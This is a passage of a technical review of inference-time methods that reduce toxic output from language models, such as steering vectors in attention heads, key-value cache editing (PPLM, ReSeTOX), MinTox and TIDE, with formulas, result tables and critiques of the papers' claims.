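However, one head can't move the residual stream in every direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes a head's combined value and output matrices as a low-rank map, whose outputs all lie in a small subspace. In Alpaca-7B, a head output has 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096. If the toxic direction has no special relation to a head's 128-dimensional subspace, the shortest vector that removes one unit of toxicity through that head is typically about √(4,096/128) ≈ 5.7 units long. Most of that vector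 changes something other than toxicity. Spreading the change over several heads reduces this problem.

A fixed vector also applies the same shift when there is nothing to cancel. If harmless text has a value of zero along the toxic direction, the change in the example moves it to −1.6.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to use the difference between two averages, as *CausalDetox* does. Of all affine functions (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) that make the average toxic representation equal the average non-toxic one, adding the difference between the averages changes the representations least, measured by squared distance. Afterwards, no linear classifier can distinguish the two groups better than chance.

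This guarantee depends on moving only the toxic representations. *CausalDetox*'s global version adds the vector to the selected heads on every input, which shifts toxic and non-toxic representations equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This shift can still make toxic output less likely, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Even when the averages match, a nonlinear component may respond differently to the two groups. Suppose that after steering, the toxic texts have values of −1 and 1 along the toxic direction and the non-toxic texts are all at zero, so both groups average zero. The neuron in the example still adds 1.8 to one of the toxic texts and nothing to the others. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear classifiers may still detect the difference, and derive a second method that also matches how the representations vary around their averages.

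Adding one vector per head assumes that toxicity corresponds to roughly the same linear direction in every context. *CausalDetox* questions this assumption because toxic language takes many forms, and it also constructs vectors that depend on the input.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores the rescaling before each part of a layer, which commonly divides the vector by its root mean square. This turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If an intervention lowers the first entry from 3 to 1, rescaling gives (0.34, 1.37) instead. The second entry is now about a fifth larger, although the intervention didn't change it directly. Removing a toxic signal can therefore strengthen everything else in the stream, including signals that lead to toxic text in other ways.

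Real models also have dozens of layers, each of which may amplify, reduce or replace the change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v at one layer does not just add v, or some simple function of v, to later states, because the feed-forward layers and the rescaling are nonlinear and later heads draw different information from other positions. Later components may also compensate for a removed one, which researchers call self-repair. The note concludes that steering methods have to be judged by their results, because the additions in the architecture don't guarantee that steering will work.

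Finally, the example has only one toxic direction. In a real model, a slur, a threat and a sarcastic remark may depend on different directions and neurons, and an edit that cancels one direction may leave the others unchanged or strengthen them. An attention change with a small effect in the example could have a large effect in a real model, or the reverse.

### Why a search among heads is not enough

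*CausalDetox* chooses attention heads by ranking them on how strongly they are linked to toxicity. Some heads will always rank highest, even if most of the toxic signal comes from somewhere else. To compute the scores, Wang and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output and an estimate of what the heads have in common. They derive that estimate from head outputs too, so the linear model doesn't include feed-forward outputs. If a feed-forward layer produced a toxic signal and a head in the next layer only passed it on, the head could still score highly. The researchers say they don't claim to have fully identified causes within the language model.

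Successful steering doesn't settle the question either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers at these heads made the model more truthful. The same edit worked much less well at random heads, where it often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

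But the vectors were not the best possible ones. Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train an edit for each set of heads. Each edit had a fixed direction and a strength that varied with the head outputs. Editing 16 random heads this way often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices across all heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

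The experiment concerned truthfulness, so toxicity might behave differently. But for any behaviour, steering a head successfully doesn't show that the behaviour originates there, because an added vector can cancel a signal that another component produced. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly argues that editing a fact successfully by changing a component doesn't show that the component is necessary or the best one to change.

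A fairer search would include the feed-forward layers, as *Weight Patching* (2026) does. It treats attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons as the same kind of candidate, since both add vectors to the residual stream. In the worked example, removing the head eliminates 77% of the toxic signal and removing the neuron eliminates 69%, but a search confined to heads would never test the neuron.

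## Experiments that adjust stored keys and values to avoid toxic words

A program can steer attention without first deciding which heads matter. It can measure how a toxicity score would respond to a small change in each cached key and value, then change all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the score. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, called PPLM. It ran on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

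### Editing the cache before each token

PPLM needs a classifier that recognises the property to control. For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on labelled online comments. Before the model writes a token, the program runs it forward, applies the classifier to its final internal vectors, and works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the effect of each cached number on the classifier's result. It then updates the cache:

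ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here H is the key-value cache, ΔH is the change to it, which starts at zero, and p(a | H + ΔH) is the classifier's probability that the text has property a. To make the text less toxic, the program moves ΔH against the gradient for "toxic". Dathathri and colleagues made ten such updates per token with α = 0.02 and γ = 1. Setting γ to 1 gives every step the same length within a layer. The model then recomputes its next-token probabilities from the edited cache.

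On their own, these updates produce nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises departures from the original model's probabilities and samples from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and original distributions.

The experiments edit the cache because earlier text can influence later tokens only through the stored keys and values, so an edit there has a lasting effect. This doesn't require toxicity to be encoded in attention, because the gradient also passes through the feed-forward layers on its way back from the classifier and so reflects how those layers will respond to the edit.

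Four volunteers labelled the generated texts as toxic or not. With adversarial triggers, strings optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text, the method reduced the toxic share from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts, the share fell from 12% to 4% for texts that began with "Jews" and from 10% to 6% for "Asians", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

Other experiments in the paper show that steering too strongly can make the text worse. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards science with a large step size, it ended up repeating the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented this in their examples. When they steered sentiment, editing the cache raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

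Human raters judged 46.9% of PPLM's texts to be on the intended topic, compared with 35.7% when the program only raised the output probabilities of listed topic words. PPLM also produced related words that weren't on the list. Editing the cache can apparently shift a text's topic, which matters for toxicity that doesn't depend on particular words.

### How ReSeTOX works

García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, adapted the idea to translation, where the aim is narrower. The system should keep insults that are in the source but not introduce new ones. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presented the NLLB-200 translation models, calls this error "added toxicity" and says it occurs when the system mistranslates a harmless word or hallucinates a toxic word that corresponds to nothing in the source.

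NLLB-200 has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In each decoder layer, self-attention draws on the words translated so far, and cross-attention draws on the encoder's output. The decoder uses beam search, which keeps several partial translations (five in these experiments), extends each, and returns the most probable complete one.

ReSeTOX runs a toxicity detector on the partial translation at every step. If the detector finds toxicity, ReSeTOX makes one gradient update to the decoder's cached keys and values, recomputes the next-token probabilities and scores the beam again. Otherwise, beam search continues as usual.

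The update tries to reduce a loss with two parts. Let pₖ be the original probability of candidate token k, qₖ its probability after the edit, and TCₖ the detector's score, from 0 to 1, for the sentence that ends in that token. The part that measures toxicity is

toxicity loss = −Σₖ qₖ log tₖ, where tₖ = exp(1 − TCₖ) / Σⱼ exp(1 − TCⱼ)

The formula is simpler than it looks. Since −log tₖ equals TCₖ plus a constant, the loss is essentially the expected toxicity of the next token. The program computes it over the most probable candidates only. The other part measures how far the edit has moved the model from its original predictions:

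faithfulness loss = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

García Gilabert and colleagues gave faithfulness a weight of 0.8 and toxicity a weight of 0.2. Suppose a toxic word has a probability of 0.60 and a toxicity score of 1, and a harmless word has a probability of 0.40 and a score of 0. Before the edit, the toxicity loss is 0.91 and the faithfulness loss is zero, so the weighted total is 0.183. If an edit makes the two words equally likely, the toxicity loss falls to 0.81 and the faithfulness loss rises to 0.02, which lowers the total to 0.179. If the edit instead lowers the toxic word's probability to 0.30, the total rises to 0.270. The total is lowest when the toxic word's probability is about 0.54, which still makes it the more likely word.

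So how does ReSeTOX manage to change the word at all? A likely answer is that it takes a single step, which can overshoot the minimum. The faithfulness loss also has zero slope while the edited and original predictions are identical. On a first update from an untouched cache, it therefore has no influence on the direction of the step, and the step size does most of the work of limiting the change. (The update formula as printed adds the gradient of the loss. Reducing a loss requires subtracting it.)

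The paper's subtitle describes the method as "re-learning attention weights", which is only partly accurate because only the edits to keys change the attention weights within a layer. ReSeTOX edits keys and values together, so we can't tell from its results which edit removed a toxic word.

### Results in 164 languages

García Gilabert and colleagues tested the smallest NLLB-200 model, with 600 million parameters, on HolisticBias. This dataset contains more than 472,000 English sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent." They used only the sentences whose translations already contained added toxicity according to ETOX, a word-list detector. ReSeTOX reduced flagged translations by 57% on average across 164 languages.

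The reduction varied widely by language. Flagged Spanish translations fell from 981 to 314 and Italian ones from 821 to 197, but Portuguese ones fell only from 1,471 to 911 and South Levantine Arabic ones from 981 to 806.

Some of the corrections are accurate. The model had translated "a stinky guy" into French with an obscenity, and ReSeTOX replaced it with "puant", the correct word. In other cases, ReSeTOX removed the obscenity but didn't restore the meaning. In Spanish, the model had mistranslated dreadlocked grandfathers as grandfathers with breasts, and ReSeTOX changed them to "daring" grandfathers. In Catalan, a "shaggy veteran" became just a veteran. García Gilabert and colleagues say that the beam search candidates usually don't include the correct translation, so rescoring them usually can't recover it.

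ReSeTOX kept 99.5% of the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, on FLORES-200, a general test set. But translations of that set contained almost no added toxicity. ETOX flagged one to three translations in each of the six languages the researchers examined, and all were false positives. The 99.5% figure therefore mainly shows that ReSeTOX leaves harmless translations alone. For the flagged HolisticBias sentences, translations kept about 95% of their original similarity in meaning to the source, as computed by another model. In Russian, this similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

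When ETOX wrongly flags a sentence, ReSeTOX can remove harmless content. In one case, ETOX flagged a French sentence explaining that *Homo erectus* means "upright man", probably because of the word "Homo", and ReSeTOX dropped the explanation.

Three native Spanish speakers compared 200 of the translations in pairs and preferred ReSeTOX to the original model for both accuracy and toxicity. This result was somewhat favoured by the instructions, because the raters were instructed to prefer a translation that omits a phrase to one that mistranslates it. Still, ReSeTOX is better than deleting every listed word. ReSeTOX raised the perplexity of the Spanish translations from 147 to 259, while deletion raised it to 660 because it leaves sentences such as "Hello, I am a grandfather without".

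### Is the toxic word choice in attention?

García Gilabert and colleagues also compared editing the decoder's self-attention cache with editing its cross-attention cache in English-to-Spanish translation. The two worked about equally well, but editing self-attention was slightly better on both toxicity and quality, so they used it for the main results. Editing both caches at once damaged the translations much more.

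This makes it doubtful that ReSeTOX finds where a toxic word is stored. The two caches hold different information, one about the translation so far and the other about the source, yet gradient updates to either one could steer the decoder away from the word. A simpler explanation is that both caches feed into the same later computation, and a small change to either is often enough to change which word the decoder picks. Because editing a cache also indirectly affects later parts of the model, the toxic association could be in attention, in the feed-forward layers or in the matrix that produces the logits.

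The ReSeTOX researchers estimated how much each translation depended on the source sentence, as opposed to the words already translated. In languages with little training data, ReSeTOX removed more toxicity where the source contributed less (a correlation of −0.39). They conclude that it works better on hallucinated toxic words than on mistranslated ones. That makes sense, since adjusting the stored keys and values might correct a decoder that is relying too little on the source, but would not remove a wrong association learned from bad training pairs. The conclusion is tentative, though, because the correlation was only −0.07 for languages with plenty of data.

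MinTox, a rival method that leaves keys and values unchanged, further weakens the case for adjusting attention. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. MinTox translates a sentence normally and runs ETOX on the result. If ETOX finds a toxic word in the translation and none in the source, MinTox bans that word and repeats the beam search. Marta Costa-jussà had also worked on ReSeTOX, and the paper compared the two methods on the same 600-million-parameter model.

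| | No mitigation | ReSeTOX | MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, flagged translations | 0.407% | 0.232% | 0.030% |
| FLORES-200, flagged translations | 0.592% | 0.585% | 0.033% |
| FLORES-200, BLEU | 17.96 | 16.59 | 17.29 |

MinTox removed 92% of the flagged toxicity on HolisticBias, and ReSeTOX removed 43%. ReSeTOX also kept only 92% of the BLEU score in this test, compared with 99.5% in the original paper. The FLORES-200 toxicity figures probably matter less than they seem, because most of what ETOX flags there may be harmless.

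MinTox also has a built-in advantage because it bans the same words that ETOX counts. An insult that isn't on their shared list gets past both the filter and the test. When MinTox ran on a speech translation system, a native speaker checked the Spanish results and found 17 insulting translations that ETOX had missed, 16 of which used "burro" (literally "donkey"). An earlier version of the paper (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example from Russian, in which MinTox replaced a word for "whore" with the same word in a different grammatical case that wasn't on the list.

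ReSeTOX is open to the same objection. For 158 of the 164 languages, ETOX triggered the edit, supplied the toxicity loss and scored the result. In the other six, the researchers also scored the translations with Detoxify, a trained classifier. When ETOX guided the edits, toxicity fell by 65.8% as measured by ETOX and by 58.9% as measured by Detoxify. This suggests that most of the improvement in those languages was real, although both detectors could miss sarcasm or contempt expressed in polite words.

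### Translation and cache editing after ReSeTOX

Later translation systems used the simpler approach. *Seamless* (2023) describes a speech and text translation system from Meta that combined MinTox with a filter to remove training pairs in which only one side was toxic. More recent work has focused on the detector. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduced OmniTOX, a trained classifier that covers 1,600 languages. Classifiers like this can be compared by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. OmniTOX averaged 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the previous best classifier. A better detector could improve any of these methods, because each relies on a detector to trigger it.

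*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that accurate translation also matters for moderation. Some systems translate text into English before checking it for toxicity, and the translation can introduce abuse or hide abuse in the original.

Researchers have continued to edit the key-value cache, but largely for other purposes and without computing gradients for every token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds precomputed vectors to the cached keys and values of particular tokens. It does this once, before generation, to make a model reason step by step.

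*Knowledge Packs* (2026) helps separate the effect of keys from that of values. Adding steering vectors to both reduced the coherence of the text to 27%. Many current models rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position, so adding keys from different positions produces garbage. Values aren't rotated, and editing them alone steered the text. In both models tested, editing values in the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing them in every layer. PPLM and ReSeTOX didn't have the problem with keys, because GPT-2 and NLLB-200 don't rotate them and the gradient was specific to each position anyway. For current models that do rotate keys, values look like the safer target.

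### Changing the input embeddings instead

TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, is the closest recent relative of PPLM. It follows an estimated gradient of toxicity to change the prompt's embeddings, rather than editing the cache directly. This also changes everything the model then computes from the prompt, including the keys, values and feed-forward activations.

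TIDE doesn't work backwards through the network. It adds random noise to the prompt embeddings, lets the model write a continuation, and checks whether the toxicity score went up or down. Averaging over N such trials gives

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ

where X holds the prompt embeddings, Φ is the toxicity score of the continuation, Uᵢ is the noise and μ sets its size. The program takes a step of fixed length against g. It limits how far the embeddings can turn from their original direction, and it stops once the score is below 0.5. With N = 16, the setting for Llama 3.1 8B, each step requires 17 continuations.

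The edited embeddings still decoded to exactly the original prompt, so tiny shifts within each word's region of the embedding space were enough to change the continuation.

The main comparison used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The model generated three 20-token continuations of each prompt. In the table, the toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

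| Method | Toxic rate | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 62.1% | 0.579 | 4.20 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

TIDE's toxic rate of 0.3% is impressive but partly guaranteed by its design, because TIDE keeps going until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and Perspective also does the grading. The average maximum toxicity is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the stronger setting of RAD does slightly better than TIDE but produces less natural text. TIDE also kept its advantage at similar perplexity when Detoxify did the grading, so the advantage doesn't come only from quirks of Perspective.

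SASA did poorly here because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the most probable token almost certain to be chosen, and SASA's adjustments were too small to change the choice. In its own evaluation, SASA had more than halved the toxic rate of Llama-2-7b. TIDE has difficulty at higher temperatures instead, because the continuations vary more from run to run and it needs more of them to estimate a useful gradient. It's also slow, taking up to about 9 seconds per prompt compared with about 1 second for RAD.

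## Experiments that add steering vectors to attention heads to reduce toxic text

PPLM, ReSeTOX and TIDE search for an edit while the model generates text, which takes time. A faster approach is to record attention heads' outputs on toxic and harmless text and use the difference as a steering vector. CausalDetox, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, works this way. It builds on methods from 2023 and 2024 that differ in how they find the vector and which heads they steer.

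### Vectors computed for every token

Language models write more abusive text when the prompt follows a sentence such as "The following text is toxic". Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, used this tendency to find out what to remove. Before each new token, their program runs the model on two versions of the text, one with a negative prefix like this and one with a positive prefix ("The following text is polite"). For each head, it takes the output at the last token of the negative version and subtracts the output at the last token of the positive version. The result, Δ, shows how the negative prefix shifts that head. The program then runs the model on the original text and replaces each head output v with

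v − (1 + ‖Δ‖)^0.4 × (1 + s)^0.6 × Δ

where s is the cosine similarity between v and the head's output at the end of the negative prefix, or zero if the similarity is negative. The edit is therefore larger at heads that respond strongly to the prefix. Afterwards the program rescales the head outputs in each layer to their original overall length.

Leong and colleagues tested toxification reversal on GPT-2 Large with 9,907 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 38.2% to 17.5%, and the share of toxic prompts with at least one fell from 84.2% to 62.5%. Perplexity rose by about two points in both cases. DExperts, an earlier method that combines the probabilities of three models, lowered these shares to 10.0% and 42.2%. But when three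 graduate students compared outputs from the two methods, they judged toxification reversal less toxic in 18.8% of comparisons and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. The researchers suspect that DExperts had learned patterns similar to those of the automatic classifier, which would have made its output score as less toxic than it was.

Most of the improvement came from edits in the upper part of the network, as leaving out those in the lowest 16 of the 36 layers made little difference. In one example, the prompt ended with "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", and the researchers tracked the combined probability of 14 toxic verbs across the layers. In the unedited model, it rose to nearly 100% at layer 24 and ended above 20%. With the edits, it was close to zero from about layer 16 onwards. This shows that the edits affect how later layers process the text, but those layers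 contain both attention heads and feed-forward networks, so the example doesn't show which of them had been making the verbs more likely.

A fixed pair of prefixes can only bring out the kinds of toxicity the model associates with the words in them. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, therefore made separate prefixes for each prompt. The model writes several continuations, then answers yes or no to whether each one contains general toxicity, sexual content, a threat, an identity attack, profanity or an insult. For each of these six categories, the continuation with the highest probability of "Yes" becomes a negative prefix, and the least toxic continuation becomes the positive one.

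This gives several difference vectors per layer. To merge them, the program first discards the smallest entries of each vector. At every remaining position, it adds up the positive and negative entries separately, picks the sign with the larger total and keeps the largest entry with that sign. It then subtracts the merged vector from the model's attention head outputs during generation.

On toxic prompts, this method reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 85.8% to 51.9%, compared with 62.6% for toxification reversal in the same test. The text became noticeably less natural, with perplexity rising from 13.0 to 22.9, compared with 15.2 for toxification reversal. The elaborate merging procedure contributed little, giving a rate of 52.2% in a separate comparison, against 55.1% for simply averaging the vectors. Adding the vectors together reduced the rate to 24.9% but raised perplexity to 120.

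Yi and colleagues also tested 526 questions designed to draw out harmful answers. An answer such as "Yes, this is common sense" contains no rude word, but it is hateful if the question was whether disabled people are a burden. On Llama-2-chat-7B, the share of prompts that drew toxic wording fell from 32.1% to 10.0%, but the share of question-and-answer pairs that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged harmful rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.8%. The researchers say their method reduces both kinds of toxicity, and it did in the other two models they tested. They attribute the chat model's result to implicit toxicity that the classifier missed. The result could also mean that the vectors mostly changed the model's wording.

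### Fixed vectors prepared in advance

Inference-time intervention, or ITI, avoids the extra runs by preparing its vectors in advance. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it to make models more truthful. They trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each head in LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added this vector to each one's output at every token:

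α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA-7B, it raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, but random directions raised it only to 31.2%. Steering every head instead of a selection gave 35.4%.

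Because these vectors never change, together they add a single constant vector within each layer. Li and colleagues point out that the model can store this constant as an offset, with almost no loss of speed. ITI therefore adds one fixed vector to the residual stream just before each feed-forward layer that follows a steered head, and researchers use the heads mainly to find and shape that vector.

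In *DeStein*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used fixed steering vectors to reduce toxic text. They generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2 Large without a prompt, picked the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and used GPT-4 to rewrite them politely. They kept only pairs in which both texts were about equally likely under the model, so that the vectors wouldn't reflect differences in fluency. Each head's vector is its average output on the polite texts minus its average output on the toxic ones. DeStein multiplies each vector by the accuracy of that head's probe and adds the result to the head's output, for every head in the model.

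On GPT-2 Large, DeStein reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 56.7% to 6.1%, while toxification reversal reduced it to 23.5%. DeStein increased generation time by 14%, compared with 73% for toxification reversal, and raised perplexity from 27.3 to 37.8. On Llama-2-7B, DeStein reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 55.0% to 17.0% and raised perplexity from 17.7 to 29.2. Toxification reversal reduced the share to 31.8% and raised perplexity to 84.

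The researchers then changed parts of the method one at a time, using 100 prompts.

| Version of DeStein | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.203 | 39.4 |
| Same weight for every head | 0.207 | 39.4 |
| Toxic and polite pairs from ParaDetox | 0.327 | 32.1 |
| Vectors in feed-forward layers only | 0.404 | 148.1 |
| Vectors in both | 0.249 | 59.8 |

Weighting the heads by probe accuracy made almost no difference. This may be because even a useless probe has an accuracy of about 0.5, so a head that carries no information about toxicity still gets about half the maximum weight. The choice of text mattered much more. Pairs from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences and polite rewrites by people, worked less well than pairs based on the model's own toxic writing.

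The result for feed-forward layers seems to favour steering attention, though it is better evidence about where this particular kind of vector is useful than about what the feed-forward layers contribute. A perplexity of 148 suggests that the edit damaged the text in general, and a strength that suits attention heads may be too great for feed-forward outputs. A vector can also work badly in a layer for reasons unrelated to where toxicity arises.

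### How CausalDetox builds its vectors

CausalDetox keeps ITI's formula but changes how heads are chosen, and includes a version in which the vector depends on the input. Both versions need pairs of sentences that differ in toxicity and as little else as possible. If the toxic examples were mostly about politics and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the average difference would also push the model towards cooking.

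Wang and colleagues built such a collection, ParaTox, from ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech and harmless statements) and Implicit Hate (human-curated examples). For each sentence, they asked Vicuna-13B to write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase. They chose Vicuna because the Llama models they tried often refused to write toxic text. Vicuna produced a valid toxic paraphrase for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and nearly all of the Implicit Hate ones. The paired paraphrases may differ in tone, length or detail as well as toxicity, and the researchers acknowledge that Vicuna's biases could carry over. Their third dataset was ParaDetox, which has human rewrites.

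For each selected head, the global vector is the average, over all pairs, of the head's output on the non-toxic sentence minus its output on the toxic one. The program adds it, so the change is towards non-toxic text. (One sentence in the paper attaches the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" to the wrong symbols, which would reverse the direction, but an appendix and a later formula settle the matter.)

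The local version looks up the k training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the current input. It gives each example a weight that increases with its similarity and combines their differences:

local vector = Σⱼ wⱼ (non-toxic outputⱼ − toxic outputⱼ)

The weights wⱼ sum to one. A small sample of neighbours can give an erratic result, so the program mixes in the global vector:

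vector used = (1 − λ) × local vector + λ × global vector

At λ = 1 this is the global method. The researchers' best result used λ = 0.25 and 256 neighbours.

### Ranking heads by necessity and sufficiency

A probe may detect toxicity in a head's output even if the head has no influence on what the model writes. CausalDetox tries to do better with the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. The concept comes from the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, extended it to features of complex data such as images:

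PNS = P( Y(Z = z) = y and Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y )

Y(Z = z) is the value that the label Y would take if we set the feature Z to z. PNS is the probability that the label would be y if the feature were present and not y if it were absent.

Wang and Jordan illustrate this with photos that people have labelled as containing a dog or not. Grass may appear in most of the dog photos, but adding grass to a photo of a cat doesn't put a dog in it, so grass isn't sufficient. A dog's face together with four visible legs is sufficient but not necessary, because hiding one leg still leaves a dog. A dog's face alone is largely both necessary and sufficient.

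We can't observe the same case both with and without the feature, so in general even an experiment only gives a range for PNS. Suppose that forcing some feature on makes 70% of texts toxic, and forcing it off makes 20% toxic. If all of that 20% would be toxic either way, PNS is 50%. If none of it would be toxic with the feature on, PNS is 70%. Wang and Jordan use the lower end of the range,

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

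where "do" means setting the feature instead of merely observing it.

CausalDetox doesn't set anything when it ranks heads. It estimates a version of this bound from recorded head outputs and toxicity labels, using a linear model that predicts the label. For sentence i, let uᵢ be the head's contribution to the prediction, and let wᵢ be the contribution of factors that the heads have in common, such as topic and style. Both are measured as differences from their averages. The head's score is

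(1 / 2σ²) Σᵢ (uᵢ² + 2uᵢwᵢ)

where σ² is the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. The shared factors are 32 numbers per sentence, which a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct data, derives from the head outputs.

The expression in brackets equals (uᵢ + wᵢ)² − wᵢ², so the score measures how much more the predicted toxicity varies when the model includes this head as well as the shared factors. The paper equates the score with the logarithm of PNS, but the score can be above zero, which is impossible for the logarithm of a probability. The score is useful for ranking heads, but it doesn't give the probability that any of them causes toxicity.

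### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models continued sentences from the three datasets, and Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ordinary ITI, choosing heads by probe accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the average toxicity score without steering, with ITI and with the global version of CausalDetox.

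| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250, 0.208, 0.183 | 0.299, 0.236, 0.214 | 0.475, 0.379, 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178, 0.164, 0.139 | 0.228, 0.195, 0.155 | 0.387, 0.358, 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159, 0.133, 0.121 | 0.236, 0.217, 0.194 | 0.310, 0.283, 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256, 0.173, 0.152 | 0.283, 0.167, 0.145 | 0.456, 0.435, 0.381 |

CausalDetox had the lowest score in all twelve cases. The local version, tested on Llama-3-8B with ToxiGen, lowered the score further, to 0.173. In one successful example from the paper, the unsteered model wrote "You are such a piece of trash, nobody likes you", while the steered model told the person that they were behaving badly and driving people away.

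The improvement over ITI was modest. The abstract gives it as up to 5.34%, which is the difference of 0.0534 between the two methods' scores for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, or about 12% of ITI's score. The average difference across the twelve cases was 0.025. Some of the differences are smaller than the reported variation in the individual scores. On ParaDetox, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 0.379 ± 0.053 with ITI and 0.364 ± 0.030 with CausalDetox. Still, CausalDetox did better in all twelve cases, which would be unlikely if it had no real advantage.

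Stronger steering removed much more toxicity but made the text less readable. With 72 heads and a strength of 10, Llama-3-8B's toxicity score on ParaDetox fell to 0.011. But perplexity rose from 13 to 30, and fluency, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2, fell from 1.47 to 0.45. Much of this text was too incoherent to be toxic. Mistral-7B's output broke down similarly at half that strength with only 18 heads, and its perplexity reached 72. The main results used 5 heads for Mistral and 36 for Llama and Qwen, so anyone applying the method to a new model would have to tune it again.

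Some of what Wang and colleagues write about these settings doesn't match their tables. In the tables, steering 72 heads instead of 18 reduced Llama-3-8B's toxicity on ParaDetox from 0.386 to 0.323. They write that it fell from 0.263 to 0.145, but those figures are for Implicit Hate. They also write that adding heads consistently helped on Vicuna-7B, but its ParaDetox score at strength 5 fell from 0.376 with 10 heads to 0.348 with 18, then rose to 0.358 with 36.

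In an appendix test on Vicuna-13B, the method, labeled ITI in the table, had almost no effect. The unsteered score was 0.213, and the four steered scores ranged from 0.204 to 0.215. The appendix presents this test as confirmation that the method works on larger models, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on much larger ones.

The timing results are also mixed. Ranking the heads took 6 seconds and training probes took 27, so ranking was 4.5 times as fast, not 7 times as the paper states. Steering doubled the time per response, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds. The global version could probably avoid this slowdown, since it adds a constant vector to each layer, as ITI does. The local version's search for similar examples added only another 0.02 seconds.

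In a blind evaluation, human raters also found that CausalDetox reduced toxicity, but the models lost some accuracy in arithmetic. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the selected heads to increase their PNS scores. Fine-tuning 36 heads reduced Llama-3-8B's ToxiGen score from 0.250 to 0.231, much less than steering the original model did. Combining fine-tuning with steering reduced it to 0.169.

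### Are the selected heads causes of toxic text?

Wang and Jordan's theory is about cases in which the data cause the label. For example, annotators label a photo by what it contains, so changing the photo can change the label. In CausalDetox, the "data" are head outputs, and the label records whether the sentence the model has just read is toxic. Changing a head's output wouldn't change that label, because the sentence was toxic or harmless before the model read it. A high score therefore suggests that the head responds to toxicity in its input. Only an intervention can show whether the head also makes the model write toxic text.

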